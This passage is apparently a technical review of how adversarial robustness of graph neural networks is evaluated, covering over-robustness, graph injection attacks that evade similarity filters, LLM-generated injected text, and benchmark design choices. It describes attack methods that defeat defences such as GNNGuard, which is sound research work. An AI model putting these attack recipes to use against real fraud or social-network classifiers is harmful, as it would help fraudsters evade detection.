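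Three models might all start with A. The first switches to B after one added link, which is a real error and makes the altered graph an adversarial example. The second switches at the third link, when it should. The third keeps A through five added links, by which time the chance that A is right has fallen to about 9%. Gosch and colleagues call this failure to switch over-robustness. The third model scores best on a conventional benchmark, but from the third link on, the score measures only how little the model responds to its links. Even a model that answered A for every node in every graph would do well by that measure, because its predictions would never change.

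Let $f$ be the model under test, $g$ the reference, $G$ the original graph and $G'$ the altered one, and suppose $f(G)=g(G)$. The altered graph is adversarial if $g(G')=g(G)$ but $f(G')\neq f(G)$, and over-robust if $g(G')\neq g(G)$ but $f(G')=f(G)$. This rule is all-or-nothing, so it treats small errors near the boundary the same as large ones. At −0.12, A still has a 47% chance of being right, so a model that keeps A after the third link is hardly worse than one that switches.

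The toy model's prediction rule has the same form as the block-model formula, with the node's own score counting as much as one neighbour. If that rule were also the best possible, every successful attack on the toy nodes would have changed the correct answer rather than exposed an error.

### How often a permitted attack changes the answer

Gosch and colleagues generated training graphs of 1,000 nodes with $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$, which give a node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in the Cora citation graph. They then added one new node at a time, 1,000 times per graph, and attacked only that node's links, after training. They repeated this for several values of $K$, the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. With these values of $p$ and $q$, each link shifts the log-odds of a node's class by about 1.44. The features of a node at the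 centre of its class contribute log-odds of $K^2/2$, which is about as much as a third of a link at $K=1$ and nearly nine links at $K=5$.

There is a proof that the Bayes classifier's answer for a node changes with the fewest edits when the attacker adds links to the other class or cuts links to the node's own class, and that every such edit counts equally. The last four columns give the percentage of test nodes whose best answer, as given by the Bayes classifier, changed after the attacker used the whole budget to add links to the other class.

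| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and links | 1 link | 3 links | As many links as the node's degree | Degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

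The original Nettack experiments let the attacker change as many links as the target node's degree plus two. At $K=1$, this budget is enough to change the correct answer for practically every node, so a model that kept its prediction under all such attacks would be wrong about almost all of the altered graphs at the limit of the budget. Changing only three links is enough for nearly half the nodes.

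The table describes what a budget permits, so it is weaker evidence against published attacks than it may seem. An attack that stops at the first wrong prediction often stops well before the correct answer changes, and Gosch and colleagues found many true adversarial examples within the same budgets. The figures also count one carefully chosen graph per node, not all the graphs the budget allows.

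Nettack's check on the degree distribution doesn't ensure that an attack leaves the correct answer unchanged. Two links can swap ends without changing any node's degree, and enough swaps can turn a graph where most links join nodes of the same class into one where most join nodes of different classes.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To put a number on over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many link changes a model withstands, divide by the node's degree and average over the test nodes. They do this once in the conventional way, for $R(f)$, and once counting only changes that leave the reference answer alone, for $R(f,g)$. The over-robust share is

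$$R^{\text{over}} = 1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)} .$$

In the worked example, one model keeps predicting A through all five links, but A is still the correct answer for only two of them. The other three links make its over-robust share 60%.

The next table gives this share, as a percentage, for a budget equal to the target's degree. The "weak" attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. MLP is an ordinary neural network that uses only features. Label propagation ignores features and spreads the known classes along the links.

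| Model | Accuracy, $K=0.5$ | Weak attack, $K=0.5$ | Nettack, $K=0.5$ | Weak attack, $K=2$ | Nettack, $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 57.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| GCN | 71.5 | 30.3 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 0.8 |
| GAT | 77.6 | 29.2 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2 | 13.7 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

No attack on links can change the MLP's predictions, so its conventional robustness is perfect, but over a third of that robustness is misplaced under the weak attack at $K=0.5$. The GCN's misplaced share is nearly as large. The GCN receives features and links but not the known classes of a node's neighbours, so a B neighbour with A-like features pushes its prediction towards A. The Bayes classifier does use those classes, so part of the gap comes from information the GCN lacks. Label propagation supplies some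 of that information. Adding label propagation to the GCN reduced over-robustness and, where links mattered most, raised accuracy considerably. At $K=5$ it lowered the GCN's accuracy by about one point.

The GCN's over-robust share at $K=2$ almost disappears under Nettack, whose surrogate resembles a GCN, because the attack usually flips the GCN's prediction before it changes the correct answer. The GCN therefore reacts too much to some links and too little to others.

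The most useful result for ranking defences is that strong attacks produced the same order of models whether or not the score accounted for changes in the correct answer. With weak attacks, the order could change considerably. A benchmark that relies on weak transferred attacks may therefore rank a model near the top because it does not use the graph's links. The easiest safeguard is to report a features-only model beside every defence. If the defence is no more accurate than that model, it may be robust only because it does not use the graph.

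Gosch and colleagues also prove that, for a newly added node, a model can reach the best possible robustness without losing accuracy. The result depends on their definition, which requires a robust model to agree with the most accurate classifier and to change its answer when that classifier does. A defence that loses accuracy to keep its predictions fixed is designed for a different goal. Robustness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that always gave the opposite of the best answer would have no adversarial or over-robust examples, since both definitions require the model to be correct before the graph is changed.

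### A fraudster is still a fraudster

A random-graph model is much simpler than a real network. Its two classes are equally common, whereas fraud, for example, is usually rare. Its links form independently, so it has no circles of friends, and it has few hubs (nodes with very many links). Gosch and colleagues found similar over-robustness in a second model that does produce hubs, so the finding does not depend on hubs being scarce.

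Gosch and colleagues had no reference classifier for real graphs, so they could only look for behaviour that resembled over-robustness. On Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction for the median paper with a single link did not change even after more than ten links to papers of another class were added. They suspect over-robustness in the quarter of predictions that were hardest to change. They may be right, but a paper's words could determine its topic no matter how many odd links are added.

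A more basic difficulty is that "the correct answer" can mean either a node's true class or the best guess from the graph. An attack that changes the Bayes classifier's output changes the best guess for someone who takes the graph at face value, but not the class that was randomly assigned to the node. This distinction matters little in a block model, where the aim is to use evidence well, but it matters a great deal in fraud detection. An account that sells fake reviews remains fraudulent whatever links its owner adds, so a model that keeps flagging it is correct, even if the links alone would now suggest that the account is legitimate.

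The formula can account for this if its probabilities describe how attackers behave. Let A be fraud and B legitimate. The three added links counted against fraud only because fraudulent accounts were assumed to link to legitimate ones at the low rate $q$. If fraudsters deliberately make such links as often as honest users do, a link is equally likely under both classes and is not evidence for either. The total then stays at 3.24, and flagging the account is still the best answer. A defence that ignores links anyone can easily create uses the evidence sensibly, although it would count as over-robust under the block-model test.

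An attack can also change the correct answer. Gosch and colleagues describe an adversary who takes over a legitimate account, such as that of a social media user, and tries to go unnoticed. The account is no longer legitimate, so a model that still labels it "legitimate" because its old profile looks fine is over-robust in the ordinary sense of the word. A conventional benchmark would count that unchanged answer as a success.

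Benchmark builders have to decide, for each dataset, whether links help determine the true label or are only evidence for it. A person's community in a social network consists largely of their links, so rewiring those links can move the person to another community. Links are only evidence of a paper's topic or a reviewer's honesty, and rewiring them changes neither. For these labels, over-robustness is a sign that a model may be underusing useful evidence, and judging whether that is a fault requires knowledge of the attacker.

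### Injected nodes that do not fit in

Even when an attack leaves the target's correct label unchanged, the nodes it injects may be unlike any in the real graph. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, explain why this happens and how much it distorts results. For a simplified GNN without defences, they prove that injection can do at least as much harm as modification on the same budget or less. Wherever a modification attack would link nodes $u$ and $v$, an attacker can instead inject a new node between them, choose its features to have the same effect, and then keep adjusting those features to do more harm.

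Each adjustment also makes the new node less like its target. Chen and colleagues measure the damage by comparing a node's features $X_u$ with those of its neighbours:

$$h_u=\text{sim}\Big(\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(u)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\;X_u\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of neighbours, $d$ is degree and sim is cosine similarity. They call this node-centric homophily. After an ordinary injection attack, the graph has a group of nodes with values far below any in the original, while modification attacks hardly shift the distribution. A defence can remove links between very dissimilar nodes and undo most of the attack.

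Their remedy is to build similarity into the attack's objective:

$$\max_{G'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(G'),y\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{u\in V_{\text{in}}}h_u .$$

Here $V_{\text{in}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to fitting in. Chen and colleagues rejected a hard rule that deletes unsuitable links after an ordinary search, because it would delete every injected link. Filtering an old attack to satisfy the constraints on a social bot carries the same risk.

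The results on Cora show how much this matters. Each figure is the percentage accuracy of the best defence in its group. The hardened group includes defences combined with layer normalisation or adversarial training.

| Attack | Best defence that removes dissimilar links | Best hardened defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 87.3 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 85.7 |
| TDGIA with the similarity term | 57.0 | 79.5 |

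The two groups look almost equally good against ordinary TDGIA. With the similarity term, they are more than 22 points apart, and the first group does worse than a features-only network, which scored 61.8%. The added term also makes the attack somewhat less effective against an undefended GCN as $\lambda$ increases. Choosing a benchmark's strongest attack by testing only undefended models could therefore lead to the wrong choice.

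The homophily test detects features that an optimiser has made too extreme, so it detects much less when the attacker cannot invent features. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), a study of attention-based graph models, ran an attack that connects real users from other graphs and keeps their features fixed. The study found no significant drop in homophily, and no attacked test graph had a value below the lowest in the training graphs.

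An attack can pass the test and still change the correct answer, because similar features make a link look normal but don't guarantee that the correct class stays the same. Gosch and colleagues point out that their weak attack, which picks similar-looking nodes of the other class, can change a node's most likely class while barely changing its homophily.

### Injected nodes that have to be readable

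Most injection attacks insert feature vectors directly, but an attacker on a citation graph or a social network has to publish text. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of producing that text, attacking after training and keeping limits on the number of injected nodes and their links.

One method optimises a feature vector in the usual way, then uses a second model to turn it back into words. On Cora, the recovered text had a cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended vector. Adding Chen and colleagues' similarity term raised this to 0.67 and made the attack stronger, but the text was still incoherent. Another method uses GPT-3.5 to write a paper that is unlike its neighbours, off-topic, or a mixture of several topics, and then chooses the links. These papers are readable but do little damage. The table shows the accuracy (%) of an undefended GCN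 under the strongest version of each attack.

| What the attacker injects | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Freely optimised vectors | 31.1 | 38.3 |
| Vectors turned back into text | 65.8 | 58.6 |
| Text written from a prompt | 80.8 | 75.4 |

On Cora, the GCN lost 56 points of accuracy when the attacker could choose feature vectors freely and 6 points when the attacker had to use text generated by prompting. Requiring readable papers therefore removed about nine-tenths of the damage on Cora and about three-quarters on PubMed.

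A third method does better by using a simpler representation, in which each feature records whether a particular word occurs. The attack picks the most harmful words, and a language model writes a text that contains them, with several rounds of corrections if needed. On Cora, this reduced the accuracy of a GCN that used the same word features from 86.5% to about 48%. Asking for more words made the attack stronger at first, but the language model then left out more and more of them, so the attack worked best when it asked for about a tenth of the 500-word vocabulary.

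Lei and colleagues also show that a similarity threshold does little to restrict such an attack. If the target contains $k$ of the vocabulary words, the injected text may use $m$, and their cosine similarity must exceed $c$, then up to $m-c\sqrt{mk}$ of the injected words, rounded down, can come from other classes. With $k=m=20$ and $c=0.12$, 17 of the 20 injected words can come from other classes, because three words that match the target are enough to pass the threshold.

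This third attack depends on guessing how the defender represents text. When the defender switched from word features to a pretrained language encoder, the GCN's accuracy was about 78% under attack, compared with 87.2% without an attack. An evaluation that lets the attacker insert vectors assumes that the guess is always right. These experiments used GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Newer language models may write harmful text more fluently, but defenders can use newer models too.

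Defenders can also have a language model classify the target from its own text alone, which injected nodes cannot change. On a sample of PubMed papers, this was 89.8% accurate, as good as when the model also read the neighbours' text, so a defence is probably right to keep its predictions there unchanged under attack. On Cora, it was only 67.9% accurate, compared with 78.6% when the model also read the neighbours' text. The attack reduced the 78.6% to 74.8%, so ignoring the neighbours would have lowered accuracy more than the attack did.

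## Choosing the graphs, data splits, targets and victim models

An evaluation can mislead even if the attack respects the attacker's limits and doesn't change the correct answer. The researcher also has to choose the graphs, split their nodes into training and test sets, pick targets and train the victim model. Papers make these choices differently, so their scores can disagree even when they test the same attack on the same defence.

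### One procedure for every attack

Ngo and colleagues reran seven attacks under a single procedure, which took 453,461 training runs. The attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, GOttack, SGA (which searches only a small subgraph around the target) and L1D-RND, a simple baseline of their own. The paper gives the number of defences as eight in the abstract but nine in the description of the methods. Of the six graphs, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are homophilous citation graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages, and OGB-arXiv is a larger citation graph.

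For every graph but the largest, they made five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. For each split, they trained the victim with every combination of settings on a grid, such as the number of layers, and kept the combination most accurate on the validation nodes of the unaltered graph. They then trained that victim three times and attacked 50 test nodes each time, so each published rate averages 750 attacks. After each attack, they tested the existing model, which gives the evasion result, and then retrained it on the altered graph, which gives the poisoning result. The attacker could change between one and five links.

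All 50 targets are nodes that the victim model classifies correctly. Ten have the highest degree, ten have the lowest degree, ten have the largest classification margin, and ten have the smallest. The other ten are chosen at random. The original Nettack rule did not select any targets by degree.

Each attack uses the same surrogate for every victim, either a GCN or a simplified, linear version of one. Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly against some defended models, but they left out attacks tailored to a defence's mechanism. Their results therefore mostly apply to attackers who do not know which defence they face.

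### Targets of high and low degree

On the three homophilous graphs, the poisoning attacks made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets. The next table shows how the misclassification rate falls as degree rises. It averages the evasion results of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over four undefended models.

| Links at the target | Misclassified on Cora (%) | Misclassified on Citeseer (%) |
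|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 15 | 18 | 1 |

The decline is uneven. On Cora, the rate is 29% for targets with nine links and 47% for those with twelve, but the second figure has a standard deviation of 41 points, so the rise may well be noise.

A researcher can get very different averages from rates like these by changing the mix of targets. On Cora, the rate for targets with 14 links is 6%. A test on ten targets with one link and ten with 14 links would give an average of 47%. With the same model and attack, a test on eighteen targets with one link and two with 14 links would give 80%.

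In the experiments, choosing some targets by degree lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 percentage points on average. The drop was about 7 points on Cora and 15 on PubMed, and it was 26 points for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes. Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore degree overstate the strength of attacks and the fragility of GNNs.

That conclusion depends on their budget, which does not grow with the target's degree as Nettack's original budget does. It also depends on whom the attacker wants to disguise. A new fake account has few links, so the top rows of the table matter most to its operator. An average over low-degree and high-degree targets does not describe the risk for either group well, and a benchmark would do better to report the rate for each range of degrees.

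Targets must be nodes that the victim model classifies correctly, so two defences are usually tested on different targets. A defence that classifies only the easy nodes correctly is tested only on easy nodes, which makes it look more robust than it is. Attacking only nodes that every compared model classifies correctly would remove this advantage, but would leave out the nodes that only the better models get right.

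### Tuning the victim model

Many papers attack models with fixed settings not tuned for the dataset. To measure the effect, Ngo and colleagues repeated their tests on undefended models without tuning. The misclassification rates changed by 5.19 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −16.40 to +19.07 points. Under poisoning, the rate for SGA against GIN, an ordinary GNN, changed by an average of 15.27 points across the five budgets. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but some, particularly GraphSAGE, were harder to attack on PubMed.

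These differences are large enough to change which attack or defence ranks first. They are unsurprising because the settings include more than learning rates. The grid for a GCN has 2,187 combinations and includes the number of layers and whether each node takes the sum, mean or maximum of its neighbours' values. One extreme neighbour can determine the maximum but has less effect on a mean over many neighbours.

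Some defences were tuned more thoroughly than others. GRAND had 4,374 combinations of settings to choose from, GNNGuard had 48, and Jaccard-GCN had six. Some methods have fewer settings to tune, but a defence with six combinations is less likely to reach its best performance than one with thousands.

Using a validation set can help protect a model against poisoning. In *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, a study of graphs whose nodes carry text, Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) poisoned Cora with a heuristic attack that deletes links within classes and adds links between them. A GCN's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 61.3% if training did not use validation nodes, but only to 70.3% if it did. On Citeseer, the same attack lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 65.9% without validation and to 70.6% with it. Researchers who compare a carefully validated defence with an unvalidated GCN could therefore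 mistake the effect of validation for that of the defence.

Tuning for accuracy on an unaltered graph can also work against a defence. On a clean graph, a strict similarity threshold in GNNGuard mostly deletes useful links, so validation favours a lenient one. Lei and colleagues therefore built a variant called Guardual with two thresholds. It calculates them from the share $P_{\text{keep}}$ of same-class links that survive the filter and the share $P_{\text{cut}}$ of different-class links that the filter removes:

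$$\text{training: } 0.7\,P_{\text{keep}}+0.3\,P_{\text{cut}}, \qquad \text{testing: } 0.5\,P_{\text{keep}}+0.5\,P_{\text{cut}}.$$

Each threshold is the value that maximises its expression. On Photo, a network of photography products, the training threshold was 0 and the testing threshold was 0.476. Under attack, Guardual was about 11 points more accurate than GNNGuard on Photo and 8 points more accurate on Computer, a similar network of computer products. Both methods use the same filter, so the whole gain comes from how its threshold is set.

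An attack's success also depends on how closely the victim resembles the surrogate. PR-BCD, which uses a GCN as its surrogate, beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion settings when the victim was also a GCN. Against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA, it generally did worse than both Nettack and FGA. A defence built on an architecture unlike a GCN may therefore look robust to PR-BCD partly because the attack transfers badly.

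### A baseline that optimises nothing

L1D-RND uses no surrogate or gradients. For each change, it chooses with equal probability whether to add or remove a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To remove one, it draws a sample of the target's original neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the highest influence score. This score is the sum of the absolute feature values of that neighbour and the nodes around it.

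This attack performs poorly against undefended models on homophilous graphs. With five changes, it caused a GCN to misclassify 32% of targets on Cora, compared with 64% for Nettack. It ranked last of the seven attacks on average.

It did far better against defended models. Ngo and colleagues tested three defended models on three homophilous graphs at five budgets, and report that it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of the 45 evasion settings and 18 of the 45 poisoning settings. It was particularly effective against GRAND, where it ranked first in 26 of 30 settings.

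They suggest two reasons. A new link to a hub brings in information from many other nodes, and defences may be designed for the kind of change that an optimiser makes. Transfer from a GCN surrogate could also explain much of the result. An optimised attack uses its budget on links that would fool a GCN, and those links are poorly chosen against a defence that handles them differently. L1D-RND makes no assumption about the victim, so this mismatch affects it less.

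A low attack success rate under Nettack or PGD is weak evidence for a defence if L1D-RND, a simple baseline that combines random choice with a search for hubs, does more damage. The defence may still be useful, but the test has not come close to its worst case. The baseline is also fast enough for any paper to include. Attacking 50 nodes of PubMed with five changes each took under two seconds with L1D-RND and about 29 minutes with Nettack.

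### Homophilous and heterophilous graphs

The choice of graph affects the ranking of the defences more than any other choice in this benchmark. The table shows the average misclassification rate (%) over all seven attacks, for evasion with one change. The GCN row is the average of its seven published rates. A dash means that a combination has no usable result, usually because training took too long.

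| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 26.7 | 25.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 18.6 | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| RobustGCN | 26.8 | 22.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7 | 27.0 | 16.1 | 57.4 | 45.9 |

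RUNG and ElasticGNN both change the aggregation step so that very different neighbours have less influence, and NoisyGNN adds random noise during training.

GNNGuard is the best defence on the three citation graphs, with an average rate of 5.01% under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning. RobustGCN seems to give no protection on Cora or PubMed, since its rates are about the same as the undefended GCN's. On Squirrel, NoisyGNN has a much higher rate than the undefended model.

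GNNGuard's filter suits citation graphs, where most links join similar papers. In a heterophilous graph, legitimate links also join dissimilar nodes. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every link, so all seven attacks scored zero, even with five changes.

The misclassification rate of zero does not measure how well GNNGuard resists attacks. Once the model has deleted the links, it classifies each page from that page's own features, so an attacker who can change only links cannot affect its predictions. The rate also leaves out the accuracy lost by deleting the links, because it counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack.

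Suppose a model that uses links classifies 700 of 1,000 test nodes correctly, and an attacker who targets each of them in turn makes the model misclassify 70. Its misclassification rate among those 700 is 10%, and it still classifies 630 correctly. A model that has deleted all links might classify 450 correctly and still classify all 450 correctly under attack. Its rate is 0%, but under attack it classifies 180 fewer nodes correctly than the first model.

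Deleting the links could be sensible on a graph where they carry little information. Comparing GNNGuard's accuracy on the unattacked graph with that of an ordinary GNN and a features-only network would show whether that is the case here. GNNGuard's unchanging accuracy on grb-cora had already suggested that it might stop using links, and the results on Chameleon confirm that its filter can cause this.

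RUNG and GRAND need the same check, because their rates on the Wikipedia graphs are also close to zero. Ngo and colleagues call RUNG the best defence on these graphs. In an appendix, they describe the drop in GRAND's rate from about 19% on homophilous graphs to about 3% on heterophilous ones as a sharp deterioration, although a lower rate means a better defence by their own measure. Neither judgement is reliable without the models' accuracy on the unattacked graph.

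On Squirrel, GNNGuard did not shut itself off in this way and had a rate of 31.4%. The paper gives the same rate and standard deviation for evasion and poisoning, so one of the two results may be a copying error. Still, the contrast with Chameleon suggests that even two heterophilous graphs from the same source can lead to opposite conclusions about a defence.

The ranking of attacks also changes with the graph. Across budgets, Nettack had the best average rank against undefended models on the homophilous graphs and the second worst on the heterophilous ones. On Squirrel, a GCN misclassified 1.87% of its targets after one change by Nettack and 69.87% after one change by PR-BCD. A benchmark that attacked Squirrel with Nettack alone would make an undefended GCN look far more robust than it is.

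These graphs differ in density as well as homophily. Cora has about two links per node, Chameleon 16 and Squirrel 42. At one change, the average rate for undefended models was higher on the heterophilous graphs (34.0%) than on the homophilous ones (27.8%), even though one added link should matter less in a dense graph. At five changes, the rate was lower on the heterophilous graphs (46.9%) than on the homophilous ones (52.2%). Separating the effects of density and homophily would require graphs that differ in only one of them.

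### A graph that most attacks cannot handle

OGB-arXiv has 169,343 papers and about 1.2 million links, which is small compared with the graph of a social network or a bank. Only three of the seven attacks (SGA, PR-BCD and L1D-RND) could be fully evaluated within the 120-hour limit. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack took about 21 minutes for a single change at a single target, so one set of 50 targets would take more than 17 hours. SGA took about half a second per target.

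SGA was also the strongest of the three attacks by a wide margin. Under evasion, five changes with SGA caused GraphSAGE to misclassify 71.3% of targets, compared with 34.7% for L1D-RND and 28.0% for PR-BCD. Someone who used only PR-BCD because it scales well would have concluded that GraphSAGE was fairly robust.

Ngo and colleagues tested only undefended models on this graph, with a single data split. GNNGuard's lead on the citation graphs was therefore measured on only three graphs, each with fewer than 20,000 nodes. Two of the newer defences, RUNG and GCORN, already exceeded the available resources on PubMed, the largest of the three.

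### When the model has already seen the test nodes

Most of these datasets come from research on transductive learning, where the test nodes are part of the training graph. This creates a loophole in tests of evasion attacks, which *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a deliberately trivial defence. The defender trains any GNN on the clean graph and stores a copy of that graph. When somebody later asks for predictions on an altered graph, the defender discards it and runs the model on the stored copy, so the attacker's changes have no effect on accuracy.

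No genuine defence can beat this one in a transductive test. Let $\text{err}(f,G)$ be the number of test nodes that model $f$ gets wrong on the clean graph $G$, and let $\mathcal{B}(G)$ be the set of graphs the attacker may produce. The attacker may also do nothing, so $\mathcal{B}(G)$ includes $G$, and for every model

$$\max_{G'\in\mathcal{B}(G)} \text{err}(f,G')\ \ge\ \text{err}(f,G)\ \ge\ \min_{f'}\,\text{err}(f',G).$$

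If the stored model is the most accurate one on the clean graph, the defence that memorises that graph achieves the lowest possible worst-case error. Adversarial training is meant to minimise this error, so memorising the graph perfectly solves the problem as earlier papers posed it.

No real defence openly keeps such a copy, but training can have a similar effect. The adversarial training of Xu and colleagues (2019) also used self-training, in which a first model predicts the classes of all unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions as if they were true labels. The unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, which the first model saw in the clean graph. The second model therefore learns the clean-graph prediction for each test node before the attack begins.

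Gosch and colleagues measured the effects of self-training and adversarial training separately on Cora, using a GCN and a PGD attack on 10% of the links. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other models, datasets and attack strengths.

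They then came close to the silly defence with an ordinary model, GPRGNN. Its prediction has the form

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^{k}H\Big),$$

where $H$ is computed from each node's own features and $\gamma_k$ is a learned weight for information from up to $k$ steps away. If $\gamma_0$ is the only weight above zero, the links play no part. After self-training combined with adversarial training against a very strong attacker, GPRGNN kept almost constant accuracy however many links the attack changed. It had learned to behave like a features-only network and had memorised which answer went with which features. A GCN trained in the same way could not do this, because its use of neighbours is fixed, and its accuracy fell quickly.

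In an inductive test, a model cannot rely on a stored copy of the training graph, because that copy does not contain the test nodes. Inductive tests are also closer to how platforms work, since new accounts and links arrive all the time and most of them are legitimate. If every change were malicious, an operator could ignore all changes and would not need a robust model.

Adversarial training did help under these stricter conditions if the model was flexible enough. Gosch and colleagues report that, on an inductive version of Cora-ML, an attack reduced GPRGNN's accuracy by only about a quarter as much after adversarial training as after standard training. Earlier reports of success were right that the method can work, although the tests they relied on could not have shown this.

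A defence can benefit from remembering the clean graph only under evasion, because under poisoning the defender never has a clean copy. Lei and colleagues therefore use inductive splits for evasion and transductive splits for poisoning. Ngo and colleagues use transductive splits for both, so a defence could in principle gain from memory in their evasion results. Memory probably doesn't explain GNNGuard's lead, since its poisoning rate is almost as low as its evasion rate.

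Poisoning tests can overstate an attack's effect, because retraining alone may change some predictions. On Squirrel, with one changed link, RUNG's average rate was 1.7% under evasion and 13.6% under poisoning. One link among 217,073 is unlikely to have changed much of what the model learned. Retraining may instead have flipped some predictions that were already close to the decision boundary, and ten of the 50 targets were chosen for their small margins. Retraining on the unaltered graph and counting the targets that flip would show how much of the poisoning rate is due to the attack.

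### A budget for each node

Global attacks usually have one budget for the whole graph, often a percentage of its links. Gosch and colleagues point out that such a budget allows a large number of changes at a single node. On Cora-ML, they calculate that 5% of the links is 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links. The 798 apparently counts each link in both directions, so the actual number would be 399, still about 70 times the average degree. An attacker with this budget can replace all the neighbours of many nodes, which may change those nodes' correct labels.

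Their remedy is an attack called LR-BCD, a relative of PR-BCD that attacks many nodes at once under two kinds of limit:

$$\text{changed links in the graph}\le\Delta, \qquad \text{changed links at node } i\le\Delta_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Attacks on single nodes had long used local limits. According to Gosch and colleagues, LR-BCD is the first attack to apply them while attacking a set of nodes together.

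The toy model from the beginning shows how a local limit can protect a node that is easier to flip under a shared budget. Node A scores +1 and has two neighbours at +1, so its total is 3 and four changes flip it. Node B scores +1 and has twelve neighbours at +1 and eight at −1, so its total is 5 and six changes flip it. With a shared budget of ten, the attacker can flip both. If changes at each node are limited to half its degree, the attacker can make only one change at A, which is too few to flip it, but ten at B, which is more than enough.

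Local limits of this kind therefore reverse the usual finding that nodes of low degree are the easiest to attack. They help keep the correct answer fixed, because one new link can transform the neighbourhood of a node that has only two. But they are a less realistic description of an attacker, since someone running a new account can add as many links as other people will accept. A benchmark can include limits for both purposes, as long as its documentation states the purpose of each.

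### What the features contain

Older benchmarks describe a paper by its word features. A language model used as a text encoder can instead turn the text into a vector that reflects its meaning. Lei and colleagues compared several text encoders on ten graphs of papers, web pages, social media users and products. They tested ordinary GNNs, defended GNNs and GraphLLMs (language models adapted to classify nodes in a graph).

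How much a defence seems to help depends on the graph, even when the word features and the kind of attack are the same. The next table shows accuracy percentages before and after an evasion attack that changes links in an inductive test.

| Model | Cora | PubMed | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.0 → 66.1 | 86.8 → 80.1 | 81.9 → 20.4 |
| GRAND | 85.1 → 71.9 | 87.8 → 82.5 | 81.5 → 48.6 |
| RUNG | 81.7 → 78.0 | 85.7 → 85.7 | 75.0 → 75.0 |

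Under attack, RUNG was nearly 55 points more accurate than a GCN on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science, but under 6 points more accurate on PubMed. A paper's text is a good predictor of its class on PubMed, so a model there loses little accuracy by relying less on links. The attack did not change RUNG's accuracy on WikiCS, but RUNG was 7 points less accurate than the GCN before the attack. Including a features-only network in the same table would show whether RUNG still uses the links.

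The choice of encoder can reverse the ranking of the defences. Lei and colleagues ran the word-based injection attack from *Intruding with Words*, which assumes that the defender uses word features. The table shows accuracy (%) on Cora under this attack.

| Model | Word features | RoBERTa encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-Median | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| RUNG | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| GNNGuard | 67.6 | 83.2 |
| GRAND | 59.8 | 86.8 |
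| GCN | 59.3 | 85.4 |

With word features, Soft-Median ranks first and the undefended GCN last. With features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, GRAND and the GCN lead and the three other defences trail. The attack took only about two points off the GCN's accuracy in the RoBERTa test, so that ranking largely reflects how accurate the models were before the attack and doesn't show that a GCN is robust. Lei and colleagues warn of this problem, so they use strong attacks in their main tests.

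Attacks on links also work best when attacker and defender use the same encoder. A defender's GCN that used MiniLM, a small language model, had 63.0% accuracy on Cora when the attacker had also used MiniLM and 72.4% when the attacker had used word features. Switching to a newer encoder can raise a model's score against an old attack without making the model harder to attack in general.

GNNGuard gains more from a good encoder than most defences because it filters links by feature similarity. Under attacks on links in Cora, it ranked low with word features and higher with MiniLM or RoBERTa. A better encoder gives linked papers on the same topic more similar vectors and makes links between topics easier to identify. Even so, a RoBERTa threshold that removes 80% of the links between classes on Photo also removes 60% of those within a class.

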